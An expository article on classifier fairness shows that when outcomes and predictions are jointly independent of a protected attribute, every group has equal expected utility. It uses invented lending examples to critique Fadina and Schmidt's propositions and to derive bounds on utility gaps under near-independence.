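# Independence of predictions, outcomes and a protected attribute as a sufficient condition for equal group utility in classification

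## Predictions, outcomes, groups and the value of each result

Banks, universities, employers and courts use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, a place, a job or bail. A classifier is a rule that uses facts about a person to predict something not yet known, such as whether that person will repay a loan. The predictions can be wrong more often for one social group than for another, and the mistakes can harm one group more. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have therefore proposed dozens of statistical conditions under which a classifier would count as treating groups alike. Most compare rates of approval or error. A smaller body of work compares utility, which measures how much a result is worth to the person who receives it.

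If the pair (outcome, prediction) is statistically independent of a person's group, every group has the same expected utility. This theorem connects the two approaches. It is a special case of the textbook fact that variables with the same distribution have the same expected value. Fadina and Schmidt apply it to fairness in *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness*, first posted in May 2024, and it appears as Proposition 7 in a later revision, *When fairness metrics fail*.

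### One lender, two groups

Suppose a lender handles applications from two groups. Three variables describe each applicant. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if they default. The prediction, Ŷ, is the classifier's guess at Y, also 1 or 0. The protected attribute, S, is 1 for members of a group that has historically faced discrimination, for instance by race or sex, and 0 for members of the comparison group.

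The lender approves every applicant with Ŷ = 1 and rejects every applicant with Ŷ = 0. This is a simplification, because a real bank also weighs the interest rate and its business strategy, as Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) point out in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*. They argue that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, because a prediction affects people only when someone acts on it. They are right, but the simplification is harmless as long as Ŷ stands for the lender's actual decision.

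For a rejected applicant, Y is what would have happened with a loan, which the lender never observes. The set-up assumes that the decision does not affect Y. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, gives a case where this assumption fails. A prediction that a student will drop out may lead to help that keeps the student enrolled.

Outcome and prediction together allow four results. A confusion table gives the share of people who end up with each one. These are the shares for an invented lender:

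| Result | Comparison group (S = 0) | Protected group (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (Y = 1, Ŷ = 1) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Approved, defaults (Y = 0, Ŷ = 1) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Rejected, would have repaid (Y = 1, Ŷ = 0) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted (Y = 0, Ŷ = 0) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each column sums to one because the shares are probabilities within a group. They don't depend on the group's size, so a minority of 5% and a majority of 95% are directly comparable. Pₛ denotes a probability within group s; for example, P₀(Y=1, Ŷ=1) = 0.40. Statisticians call the four results, from the top of the table to the bottom, true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. These names depend on which outcome counts as "positive". Here 1 is always the good outcome, but work on credit risk often codes default as 1, which swaps false positives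 and false negatives. *Classification* lists this as a frequent source of confusion.

Six rates follow from the four cells by addition and division:

| Rate | How to compute it | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all who repay or would have repaid | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Selection rate | all approved | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 0.25 | 0.33 |
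| Success rate among the selected | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Success rate among the rejected | rejected repayers ÷ all rejected | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The true positive rate is the fraction of people who would repay a loan who get one, while the success rate among the selected is the fraction of people who get a loan who repay it. The two are easy to confuse because both have the number of approved repayers as the numerator. In this example, the protected group has a higher true positive rate but a lower success rate.

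### Independence and conditional independence

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. For the lender above, the decision Ŷ and the group S are independent because an applicant has a 50% chance of approval in either group.

Conditional independence is the same idea inside each slice of the population that a third variable picks out. Suppose a different lender receives 100 applications from each group and decides as follows:

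| Approved | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Among those who would default | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Overall | 56 of 100 (56%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

Here the overall approval rate does depend on the group, at 56% in one and 44% in the other. But in either group, an applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of approval, and one who would default has a 20% chance. So Ŷ and S are dependent, but conditionally independent given Y. The gap in approvals is due entirely to the groups' different base rates of repayment, 60% and 40%. Independence does not imply conditional independence either. The invented lender with equal selection rates approves 67% of the repayers in the comparison group and 75% of those in the protected group.

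### The five conditions

The symbol ⊥ stands for "is independent of", and a vertical bar stands for "given".

- Demographic parity means that the groups have equal selection rates: P₀(Ŷ=1) = P₁(Ŷ=1), or Ŷ ⊥ S.
- Equalized odds, also called separation, means that the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P₀(Ŷ=1 | Y=y) = P₁(Ŷ=1 | Y=y) for y = 0 and 1, or Ŷ ⊥ S | Y.
- Sufficiency, also called conditional use accuracy equality, means that people with the same prediction have equal success rates whatever their group: P₀(Y=1 | Ŷ=j) = P₁(Y=1 | Ŷ=j) for j = 0 and 1, or Y ⊥ S | Ŷ.
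- Predictive parity is the half of sufficiency that concerns the people selected: P₀(Y=1 | Ŷ=1) = P₁(Y=1 | Ŷ=1).
- Joint independence means that all four cells of the confusion table are the same in every group: P₀(Y=i, Ŷ=j) = P₁(Y=i, Ŷ=j) for every i and j, or (Y, Ŷ) ⊥ S.

People justify the three best-known conditions quite differently. Demographic parity fits the view that all groups have an equal claim to whatever is on offer. Equalized odds is based on the idea that the outcome measures merit, and that no group should bear more than its share of the classifier's mistakes. Sufficiency requires that, once the prediction is known, a person's group gives no further information about the outcome. According to *Classification*, ordinary training often comes close to sufficiency without anyone aiming for it, so imposing it may change little in practice.

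All five conditions depend only on the joint distribution of Y, Ŷ and S, which consists of eight probabilities when there are two groups and Y and Ŷ are binary. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such conditions "oblivious". An auditor can check them without inspecting the model or anyone's income or credit history, but cannot tell from the distribution alone why a gap exists, because deliberate discrimination by a loan officer and a long history of unequal wages can produce the same eight probabilities.

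These papers use the word "independence" for two different conditions. In fairness writing it nearly always means demographic parity, which requires only the prediction to be independent of the group. *Classification* uses it that way, and *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists "independence, statistical parity, or demographic parity" as a single criterion. Fadina and Schmidt use "Independence" as the heading for the joint condition, (Y, Ŷ) ⊥ S, and they warn that independence between the prediction and the group is not enough for the theorem.

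Joint independence is much the stronger of the two. Adding the two "approved" cells gives the selection rate, so equal cells imply equal selection rates. Adding the two "repays" cells gives the base rate, so equal cells also imply equal base rates, which none of the other four conditions requires. Every other rate in the list is a ratio of cells or sums of cells. A classifier that satisfies joint independence therefore satisfies the other four conditions wherever the rates exist. The implication does not hold in reverse. The invented lender has identical selection rates, but none of its four cells match across the groups. *Classification* describes how this could happen in hiring, when a company picks carefully from one group and carelessly from another at the same rate.

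Joint independence is fairly obscure as a fairness condition in its own right. *Classification* uses it only as a step in proofs that other conditions conflict. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2023) made it a criterion in *Equal Confusion Fairness*. They argued that practitioners can cherry-pick among dozens of metrics, most of which are calculated from the confusion table, so an auditor should compare the whole table across groups. They check the criterion with a chi-squared test, which assesses whether two categorical variables are related, in this case a person's group and their cell in the table. They concede that the criterion is strict.

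Names for the other conditions vary too. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* puts sufficiency and predictive parity under one heading. The list above follows Scantamburlo and colleagues, who treat predictive parity as the weaker of the two.

### What a result is worth

None of these conditions accounts for how a loan affects the borrower. This omission matters because a loan is good for a borrower who repays and can be very bad for one who does not. In Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example, a borrower who keeps up the payments ends up with 310,000, one who defaults and has to sell the house with 160,000, and a rejected applicant with 190,000, so the defaulter would have been better off rejected. The value of a decision therefore depends on both the prediction and the outcome.

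*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) makes this criticism of the standard conditions in general, because they compare decisions across groups and leave out the consequences. It proposes giving each of the four results its own value. Comparing selection rates would be enough if an approval were worth the same to repayers as to defaulters, and a rejection were too, but this condition does not hold in lending.

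A utility table holds the four values. The one below is an illustration in arbitrary units, and it serves as the running example:

| | Approved (Ŷ = 1) | Rejected (Ŷ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Repays (Y = 1) | U11 = 100 | U10 = 0 |
| Defaults (Y = 0) | U01 = −40 | U00 = 0 |

The outcome comes first in the index and the prediction second, so U01 is the value of a loan that ends in default. Several papers use the reverse order. Rejection is worth zero whatever the applicant would have done. This sets the baseline and allows total utility to be calculated without knowing how many rejected applicants would have repaid, which cannot be observed. Fadina and Schmidt call the version with a single value for all rejections the "reduced setting".

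The same four values are assumed to apply to everyone in both groups, which is a substantial assumption. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) let the values differ by group, reasoning that a rejection hurts more when a person has few other options.

The table also gives the borrower's utilities, not the lender's, and Gupta and colleagues keep the two separate. For its lending illustration, *Classification* supposes that a lender loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is 6/7, about 86%. Using the table's values, a loan with repayment probability p is worth 100p − 40(1 − p) to the borrower on average, which is positive when p exceeds 2/7, about 29%. Applicants whose chance of repaying is between 29% and 86% would therefore gain on average from loans that lose the lender money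 on average. This means a classifier can serve the lender well without serving applicants well.

Group utility is the average value over all members of a group, including those the lender rejects. It weights each entry of the utility table by the probability of that result:

Eₛ[U] = U11·Pₛ(Y=1, Ŷ=1) + U01·Pₛ(Y=0, Ŷ=1) + U10·Pₛ(Y=1, Ŷ=0) + U00·Pₛ(Y=0, Ŷ=0).

With the running example's values, the last two terms are zero. The sum is 100 × 0.40 − 40 × 0.10 = 36 for the invented lender's comparison group and 100 × 0.30 − 40 × 0.20 = 22 for the protected group.

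Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) used this average to judge fairness before Fadina and Schmidt did. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, they proposed that a fair clinical policy should give patients the same expected utility whatever their sex or race. Each patient starts with a value of one and loses some of it if the model overstates the risk, which leads to needless treatment, or understates it, which leaves a disease unmanaged. Pfohl and colleagues admitted that this oversimplifies medicine, but they thought that people who measure benefit by accuracy were already making the same assumptions without stating them.

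The disadvantage, UD, is the comparison group's utility minus the protected group's:

UD = E₀[U] − E₁[U].

For the invented lender, UD is 36 − 22 = 14 units per applicant, even though the lender approves half of each group. A positive UD means a disadvantage for the protected group. Fadina and Schmidt use "no disadvantage" for any UD that is zero or negative, so a gap in the protected group's favour is acceptable under their definition.

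## Why joint independence gives every group the same utility

The proof is short. Group utility is a sum of four products, each the probability of a result times its value:

Eₛ[U] = Σ Pₛ(Y=i, Ŷ=j) · Uᵢⱼ, summed over i = 0, 1 and j = 0, 1.

If the pair (Y, Ŷ) is independent of S, then learning a person's group does not change the probability of any of the four results. So for every i and j,

P₀(Y=i, Ŷ=j) = P(Y=i, Ŷ=j) = P₁(Y=i, Ŷ=j),

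where P without a subscript is the probability in the whole population. The values Uᵢⱼ are the same for everyone by assumption. The two groups' sums therefore contain the same probabilities and the same values, and E₀[U] = E₁[U].

Fadina and Schmidt state the conclusion of Proposition 7 of *When fairness metrics fail* as "absence of a disadvantage", which under their definition only requires that UD is not positive. The argument proves that UD is exactly zero, so the comparison group has no disadvantage either.

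For a worked case, suppose that half of each group would repay, and that the lender approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in both groups:

| Result | Share of either group | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approved, defaults | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | −40 | −4 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
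| Group utility | | | 36 |

Each group's utility is 36 units per applicant. A different utility table would change this figure, but the groups' utilities would still be equal. If a default were worth −600 instead of −40, each group's average utility would be −20, and both groups would be better off if the lender closed.

The same proof applies to the lender's utility. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses one table of four values for the decision maker and another for the people it decides about. If the lender earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 6 on a default, its average utility per applicant is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 units in both groups. Under joint independence, a lender therefore has no financial reason to prefer applicants from one group over the other.

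### Why three equal cells are enough

Fadina and Schmidt reach the theorem through a more compact formula, their Proposition 1. A group's four cells sum to one, so any three of them determine the fourth, and the four-term sum contains one number too many. They keep the share of true positives, the share of true negatives and the selection rate, and obtain the other two cells by subtraction:

Pₛ(Y=0, Ŷ=1) = Pₛ(Ŷ=1) − Pₛ(Y=1, Ŷ=1)

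Pₛ(Y=1, Ŷ=0) = 1 − Pₛ(Ŷ=1) − Pₛ(Y=0, Ŷ=0)

Substituting these into the sum and collecting terms gives

Eₛ[U] = (U11 − U01)·Pₛ(Y=1, Ŷ=1) + (U00 − U10)·Pₛ(Y=0, Ŷ=0) + (U01 − U10)·Pₛ(Ŷ=1) + U10.

The formula is a starting value plus three corrections. Everyone starts with U10, as if the lender had rejected them and they would have repaid. The first correction moves selected people to U01, as if they all defaulted. The second moves those who repay up from U01 to U11, and the third moves rejected people who would have defaulted from U10 to U00.

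The starting value U10 is the same for both groups, so it cancels out of the difference in their utilities. That difference then depends only on the gaps in true positives, true negatives and selection rates. For the invented lender with equal selection rates, these gaps are 0.10, −0.10 and 0, and their weights are 140, 0 and −40. The disadvantage is 140 × 0.10 = 14 units, as before, and all of it comes from the protected group's smaller share of approved repayers.

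Under Proposition 2, there is no disadvantage between two groups if at least three of the four cells are equal across them. Two equal cells are not enough. Suppose that in each group, 40% of people are approved and repay, and 30% are rejected and would have defaulted. The remaining 30% are the lender's mistakes. If one group has 10% approved defaulters and 20% rejected repayers, its utility is 36. If the other has 20% approved defaulters and 10% rejected repayers, its utility is 32, even though the lender is right about 70% of the people in each group.

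Gursoy and Kakadiaris use a chi-squared test to check joint independence. For q groups and r cells, the test has (q − 1)(r − 1) degrees of freedom, which is the number of separate equalities it checks. With two groups and four cells, that number is again three (1 × 3).

### More than an equal average

Joint independence gives every group the same distribution of utility, not just the same mean. Utility is a function of Y and Ŷ, and any function of variables that are jointly independent of S is also independent of S. The median, the spread and the share of people who end up worse off are therefore equal across groups too. In the worked case, 40% of each group gain 100 units, 10% lose 40 and half neither gain nor lose.

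An equal mean guarantees none of this. Suppose a lender approves 36% of another group and all of them repay. That group also averages 36 units, but nobody in it loses anything, while one person in ten does in the worked case. The averages would also differ if a default cost 80 units instead of 40, with 32 in the worked case and 36 in the other group. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* notes that equality of group utility survives adding a constant to the whole table or multiplying the table by one. Under joint independence, equality survives any change to the table that applies to every group. People who disagree about how bad a default is, or how much risk a borrower should bear, can therefore still agree that the groups fare equally.

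Some accounts of fairness require this stronger kind of equality. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Loi and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition that economists derived from John Rawls's idea of equal opportunity. People who have made the same "effort" should face the same distribution of utility, whatever their circumstances. Effort here means everything a society holds a person accountable for, including talent and ambition. Demographic parity fits the definition if everyone counts as having made the same effort, and equalized odds fits it if the true outcome measures effort. Joint independence satisfies the definition in both cases, because it gives the groups the same distribution of results both overall and among people with the same outcome.

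### More groups, more classes and scores

The proof works for any number of groups. If S takes five values, independence makes each cell's probability the same in all five groups, so every pair of groups has a UD of zero.

The result also holds for more than two classes. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification (2026)* represents a group's confusion table as a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the outcome is i and the prediction is j. Multiplying each entry by the value assigned to that cell and summing gives the group's utility, just as with two classes. But the condition becomes much more demanding. Three classes give nine cells, so with three groups joint independence consists of 2 × 8 = 16 separate equalities.

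With more than two classes, a model can be equally accurate on a true class in two groups but make different errors in each. Suppose a hospital's model sorts patients into urgent, soon and routine, and correctly labels 80% of urgent patients in both groups. It labels the rest of the urgent patients "soon" in one group and "routine" in the other. The second mistake is presumably much worse for the patient. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures (2026)* makes this point in general terms, and defines equalized odds for many classes to require that the rate of each kind of error within each true class match across groups. This definition still allows the groups to have different shares of urgent patients, which joint independence rules out.

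Many classifiers produce a score R, such as an estimated probability of repayment, before making a decision. If (Y, R) is independent of S, any utility that depends only on the outcome and the score has the same distribution in every group. This would apply, for example, to a lender that charges lower interest to people with higher scores. Under the same condition, a single cut-off for everyone also produces decisions that satisfy joint independence. Setting a different cut-off for each group would generally break joint independence, because it would select different shares of identical score distributions.

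### Two routes to joint independence

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that two things both happen is the chance of one times the chance of the other given the first. This allows two ways of splitting a cell:

Pₛ(Y=i, Ŷ=j) = Pₛ(Y=i) · Pₛ(Ŷ=j | Y=i)

Pₛ(Y=i, Ŷ=j) = Pₛ(Ŷ=j) · Pₛ(Y=i | Ŷ=j)

In the upper line, base-rate parity makes the first factor equal across groups and equalized odds makes the second factor equal. In the lower line, demographic parity and sufficiency do the same. Either pair of conditions therefore implies joint independence. Joint independence implies all four conditions in turn, so each pair is equivalent to it. For a group in which a lender approves 48 of 60 repayers and 8 of 40 defaulters, the share of approved repayers comes out the same both ways:

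| Pair of conditions | What has to match across groups | Share of approved repayers |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate parity and equalized odds | Base rate, true positive rate, false positive rate | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 |
| Demographic parity and sufficiency | Selection rate, success rates among the selected and the rejected | 0.56 × 0.857 = 0.48 |

Demographic parity and sufficiency together imply that groups have equal base rates, although neither condition is defined in terms of base rates. A group's base rate is the average of its success rates among the selected and the rejected, weighted by the share of the group in each category. If the success rates and weights match across groups, so do the base rates. *Classification* uses the contrapositive to prove that the two conditions cannot both hold when base rates differ.

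Fadina and Schmidt give a proposition for each pair of criteria. Proposition 6(i) states that if demographic parity and sufficiency both hold, there is no disadvantage under any utility table.

Proposition 5, which concerns base-rate parity and equalized odds, also assumes that U01 = U10. In lending, this means that a loan that ends in default is worth as much to the borrower as a rejection is to someone who would have repaid. This assumption is strange, and it is false in both the running example (−40 and 0) and Fadina and Schmidt's own mortgage example (160,000 and 190,000).

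It is also unnecessary. Their proof shows that the shares of true positives and true negatives are equal, and then uses U01 = U10 to remove the selection-rate term from the three-term formula. But the two conditions already make selection rates equal, because

Pₛ(Ŷ=1) = (true positive rate × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

and all the rates on the right are the same in both groups. The worked case shows this: U01 and U10 differ, and each group still gets 36. Proposition 5 is thus correct but weaker than it could be.

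In the earlier version, *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness*, Propositions 5 and 7 are numbered 7 and 9. *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness* also calls base-rate parity "statistical parity", a term nearly everyone else uses for demographic parity. With the usual meaning, the proposition would be about demographic parity and equalized odds, a combination that the paper calls insufficient in the next sentence.

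That remark about insufficiency is true, but only just. The formula above also equals

false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × base rate.

If two groups share both error rates and the selection rate, their base rates must also match, unless the true and false positive rates are equal. Demographic parity and equalized odds together therefore imply joint independence for any binary classifier whose true and false positive rates differ. When those rates are equal, the classifier approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, as a lottery would. A lottery that approves half of all applicants satisfies both criteria, but with base rates of 60% and 40% it gives the groups utilities of 22 and 8.

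*Classification* shows that the remaining pair, equalized odds and sufficiency, implies joint independence if every cell of every group's table is above zero. The implication can fail for a perfect classifier, which leaves two cells of each table empty. A perfect classifier satisfies both criteria whatever the base rates are, so groups with base rates of 60% and 40% would get 60 and 40 units of utility.

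*Machine learning fairness notions (2020)* lists "total fairness" as the name for demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency holding at once. Demographic parity and sufficiency together imply joint independence, which in turn implies all three conditions, so total fairness is equivalent to joint independence.

### When rejected people's outcomes are unknown

A lender never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so the reduced setting gives all of them the same value, U0. With U10 = U00 = U0, Lemma 1 of Fadina and Schmidt gives group utility as

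Eₛ[U] = (U11 − U01)·Pₛ(Y=1, Ŷ=1) + (U01 − U0)·Pₛ(Ŷ=1) + U0.

The share of true negatives drops out, so utility depends only on the selection rate and the share of approved repayers, both of which a lender can get from its own records. The share of approved repayers is the selection rate times the success rate among the selected. If the selection rate and this success rate are equal across groups, so is utility. Demographic parity and predictive parity are therefore sufficient for equal group utility in the reduced setting (Proposition 8).

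With some utility tables, groups can have equal utility without joint independence, even if their base rates differ. Suppose a lender approves half of each of two groups, and 80% of approved applicants repay in both. Among the rejected, 40% of one group and 20% of the other would have repaid, so the base rates are 60% and 50%. Joint independence fails, but both groups have a utility of 36.

The convenience depends on U10 = U00. Suppose instead that a rejection lowers the utility of someone who would have repaid by 20 units, perhaps because they turn to a more expensive lender. The same two groups now have utilities of 32 and 34. Fadina and Schmidt find it plausible that a rejected student who could have finished the degree has better prospects in other fields than one who could not, which would make U10 larger than U00, but they set both to zero in their college calculations. The reduced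 setting lacks the data needed to test whether this is right.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem, and any attempt to apply it to real records, rests on three premises:

- The same utility table applies to every group.
- A person's utility depends only on their outcome and the prediction.
- The recorded outcomes are the true ones.

The first two premises are stricter than equal average utility requires. People in the same cell can value a loan differently, and loans can differ in size, as long as the average value within each cell is the same in every group. In symbols, E[U | Y, Ŷ, S] must not depend on S. Fadina and Schmidt nearly state this condition when they describe their four values as "common benchmark valuations" and warn that their results may need reformulating if the cell averages differ between groups. Wilms and Heitz let the values vary by group, in which case joint independence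 no longer guarantees equal utility. Requiring only equal cell averages guarantees equal mean utility across groups, but not equal distributions of utility.

The third premise is about evidence. The algebra holds for true outcomes, recorded or not, but an auditor has only the recorded ones. Gursoy and Kakadiaris therefore list reliable and unbiased outcome labels among the requirements of their test.

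The proof does not require an accurate classifier, groups of similar size, or the usual assumption that the decision has no effect on the outcome. For example, if a college offers a student help because the classifier predicted that the student would drop out, and the student stays, Y is 1 and the sum is calculated as before.

Fadina and Schmidt's result is limited because they compare only people with similar characteristics, such as the same credit rating or grades. Joint independence among such people gives them equal utility across groups, but the groups as wholes can still differ. Suppose strong applicants average 60 units of utility and weak applicants 10, whatever their group. If 70% of the comparison group and 30% of the protected group are strong applicants, the group averages are 45 and 25. Concluding that whole groups have equal utility requires joint independence to hold for the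 whole groups.

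## Whether independence is necessary, and what near-independence guarantees

Joint independence is sufficient for equal group utility. It is also necessary if equality must hold under every utility table, but not if it must hold only under one fixed table.

### One table or every table

Under the running table, a repaid loan is worth 100 units, a default −40 and a rejection nothing. Suppose two groups have these shares:

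| | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Approved, defaults | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Rejected | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Group utility if a default is worth −40 | 30 − 2 = 28 | 32 − 4 = 28 |
| Group utility if a default is worth −80 | 30 − 4 = 26 | 32 − 8 = 24 |

Both groups average 28 units, although none of the shares match. The protected group gains 2 units from its extra repaid loans and loses 2 from its extra defaults. These amounts cancel only at this utility for a default. If a default were worth −80, the protected group would average 2 units less than the other group.

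Equal utility under one utility table requires only one equation to hold, while joint independence requires three, so groups can have equal utility in many ways without independence. Fadina and Schmidt therefore call independence unnecessary and too strict. They are right when the table is known, because an auditor could then calculate each group's utility from its four values.

Groups with equal average benefit can still fail other utility-based definitions of fairness. In *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, Blandin and Kash (2023) call equal average benefit a viable definition, but note that a few extreme values may dominate the average. They focus instead on a definition that compares the share of each group whose benefit reaches some minimum, because it is easier to compare with ordinary demographic parity. If any gain counts as reaching the minimum, 30% of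 the comparison group and 32% of the protected group reach it, so these groups fail the test despite their equal averages.

Joint independence is necessary if the groups must have equal utility under every table. Without it, at least one of the four cells has different probabilities in the two groups. Under the table that gives this cell a value of 1 and every other cell 0, each group's utility equals its probability for that cell, so the utilities differ.

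Requiring only "no disadvantage" under every table still means UD must be zero under every table, because reversing the sign of all four values in a table reverses the sign of UD.

Requiring equal utility under sensible tables that differ only slightly has nearly the same effect as requiring it under the absurd tables the proof relies on, such as one that values only wrongful rejection. If two groups have equal utility both when a default costs 40 units and when it costs 80, subtracting one equation from the other shows that they have equal shares of approved defaulters, and therefore of approved repayers. The groups can then differ only in how rejected people split between repayers and defaulters, which doesn't affect utility if every rejection has the same value. When rejections differ in value too, three suitably different tables are enough to force joint independence. Anyone who is unsure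 what a default costs, and wants equality across the whole plausible range, needs something close to the full condition.

### Whether ε-fairness can be "maximally unfair"

Two groups' estimated probabilities will almost never match exactly, so researchers often accept a small difference. Fadina and Schmidt call a classifier ε-fair if the groups' joint distributions of outcome and prediction are at most ε apart under a chosen measure of distance. They argue that such a classifier can still be "maximally unfair" in utility, however small ε is.

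They support this with Proposition 3. If the groups' distributions differ at all, then for any number K, some utility table produces a utility gap of K. The proof constructs such a table. For example, if the comparison group's share of approved repayers is 0.01 higher, a table that sets the value of a repaid loan to K ÷ 0.01 and the other three values to zero produces a gap of 0.01 × (K ÷ 0.01) = K.

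The proposition is true, but "maximally unfair" is misleading. To get a gap of one million units, the proof sets the value of a repaid loan at 100 million. The gap is 1% of the stakes, the same as a gap of 1 when a repaid loan is worth 100. Counting in cents instead of euros would enlarge any gap by a factor of 100 in much the same way. A classifier that was maximally unfair in any natural sense would give everyone in one group the best result and everyone in the other the worst, and a classifier with a small ε does not come close to doing this.

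ε alone does not show how large the harm is. A difference of one percentage point matters far more in access to a life-saving treatment than in access to a discount. Fadina and Schmidt expect utilities to have natural bounds in practice, and their Proposition 4 uses such bounds. Let K be the largest of the three utility differences in their compact formula, |U11 − U01|, |U00 − U10| and |U01 − U10|. Let ε be the largest gap between the groups in true positives, true negatives or selection rates. Each of the formula's three terms is then at most εK, so the disadvantage is at most 3εK. With K fixed, this bound shrinks to zero as ε does.

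In the argument leading to Proposition 3, *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness* also wrongly asserts that, for all usual distances, any difference between the groups must appear in at least one of the two cells for correct predictions. The earlier pair of groups in which the lender is right about 70% of people is a counterexample. Their correct cells match, but one group has 10% approved defaulters and 20% rejected repayers, and the other has the reverse.

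The printed proof does not cover this case, because it sets U01 = U10 and so removes the only term in which the groups differ, but the conclusion still holds. If the groups match in the correct cells but not in the error cells, their selection rates must differ, as they do here (50% and 60%). A large enough U01 − U10 then produces a gap of any size in group utility.

### The tightest bound on the gap

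A better bound uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' cells. Write Δᵢⱼ for the comparison group's probability of a cell minus the protected group's. Then

UD = Σ Δᵢⱼ · Uᵢⱼ.

Each group's cells sum to one, so the four differences sum to zero. Subtracting the smallest value in the table, Umin, from every entry therefore leaves UD unchanged:

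UD = Σ Δᵢⱼ · (Uᵢⱼ − Umin).

Every bracket now lies between 0 and Umax − Umin. Cells with a negative Δ can only reduce the sum, so leaving them out gives an upper bound, and so does replacing the remaining brackets with their largest possible value. The positive differences add up to the total variation distance, TV, because the positive and negative differences are equal in total size. Hence

UD ≤ (Umax − Umin) · TV.

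Swapping the groups gives the same bound on a gap in the other direction. The bound is the best possible for a given range and distance, because a table that assigns Umax wherever Δ is positive and Umin everywhere else turns the inequality into an equality.

The total variation distance is the smallest share of one group whose results would have to change for both groups to have the same distribution of results. Each change alters a person's utility by at most the difference between the utilities of the best and worst results. The gap in average utility between the groups is therefore at most the total variation distance multiplied by that difference.

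For the invented lender with equal selection rates, every cell differs by 0.10 between the groups, so the distance is 0.20, the smallest possible for any classifier with base rates of 60% and 40%. The running table has a range of 140, so the bound is 28 units, while the actual gap is 14. The gap would reach 28 only if the table assigned 100 to everyone who repays or would have repaid and −40 to everyone else, whatever the lender decides. The whole gap would then come from the base rates, because the classifier would not affect anyone's utility.

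The bound is tighter if results with equal value count as one result. The running table values all rejections at zero, so only three results matter: a repaid loan, a default and a rejection. The differences are then 0.10, −0.10 and 0, the distance falls to 0.10, and the bound is 14 units, which equals the gap. Like the other findings for the reduced setting, this version needs only the lender's own records.

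None of this mathematics is new. Probability theorists often define the total variation distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the expected value of any function with values between 0 and 1, and a utility table is such a function after rescaling. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) uses this definition for a related problem, in which the recorded group memberships contain errors. If a model meets a fairness constraint for a recorded group, it violates the constraint for the true group by at most the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions. When the recorded size of a group is correct, this distance is at most the share of its members recorded in the wrong group.

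The same argument applies to utility. If 3% of each group have the wrong label, the distance between the groups under the true labels can exceed the distance under the measured labels by at most 0.06. With the utility table from the running example, that adds at most 8.4 units to the bound on the utility gap.

### Comparing the bounds

Fadina and Schmidt's Proposition 6(ii) gives a third bound, for classifiers that satisfy sufficiency. Let Γ be the larger of the success rate among selected people and the share of rejected people who would have defaulted. Under sufficiency, both rates are the same in every group. The gap in true positives is therefore the success rate times the gap in selection rates, which is at most Γε if selection rates differ by at most ε. The gap in true negatives is at most Γε for the same reason. Adding the selection-rate term gives a disadvantage of at most (1 + 2Γ)εK.

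Fadina and Schmidt recommend this bound particularly when Γ is small, but Γ cannot be very small for a useful classifier. If selected people succeed at least as often as rejected people would have, Γ is at least one half. The factor 1 + 2Γ therefore lies between 2 and 3, and approaches 3 as the classifier improves.

Sufficiency in fact allows an exact answer. Selected people have the same average utility in both groups, and so do rejected people, so

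UD = (gap in selection rates) × (average utility of the selected − average utility of the rejected).

Suppose a lender approves 50% of the comparison group and 45% of the protected group. In both groups, 80% of approved applicants repay and 40% of rejected ones would have. An approved applicant averages 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 72 units, so the gap is 0.05 × 72 = 3.6. The table compares the bounds for this lender and for the earlier one with equal selection rates:

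| | Equal selection rates | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Actual gap | 14 | 3.6 |
| Range × distance, three results | 14 | 7 |
| Range × distance, four results | 28 | 7 |
| (1 + 2Γ)εK | does not apply | 18.2 |
| 3εK | 42 | 21 |

The total variation bound is not always smaller than 3εK. Suppose the four values U11, U01, U10 and U00 are 100, 50, 0 and −50, and the groups' shares of the corresponding results differ by 0.05, −0.10, 0.10 and −0.05. Then 3εK is 7.5, while the total variation bound, the range times the distance, is 22.5. But these values make a default better than any rejection. If all rejections have the same value, between those of a default and a repaid loan, the three-result bound is at most two thirds of 3εK.

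### When ε measures something else

A small ε limits the utility gap between groups only if ε measures the distance between the groups' whole joint distributions of predictions and outcomes, and in much of the literature it does not.

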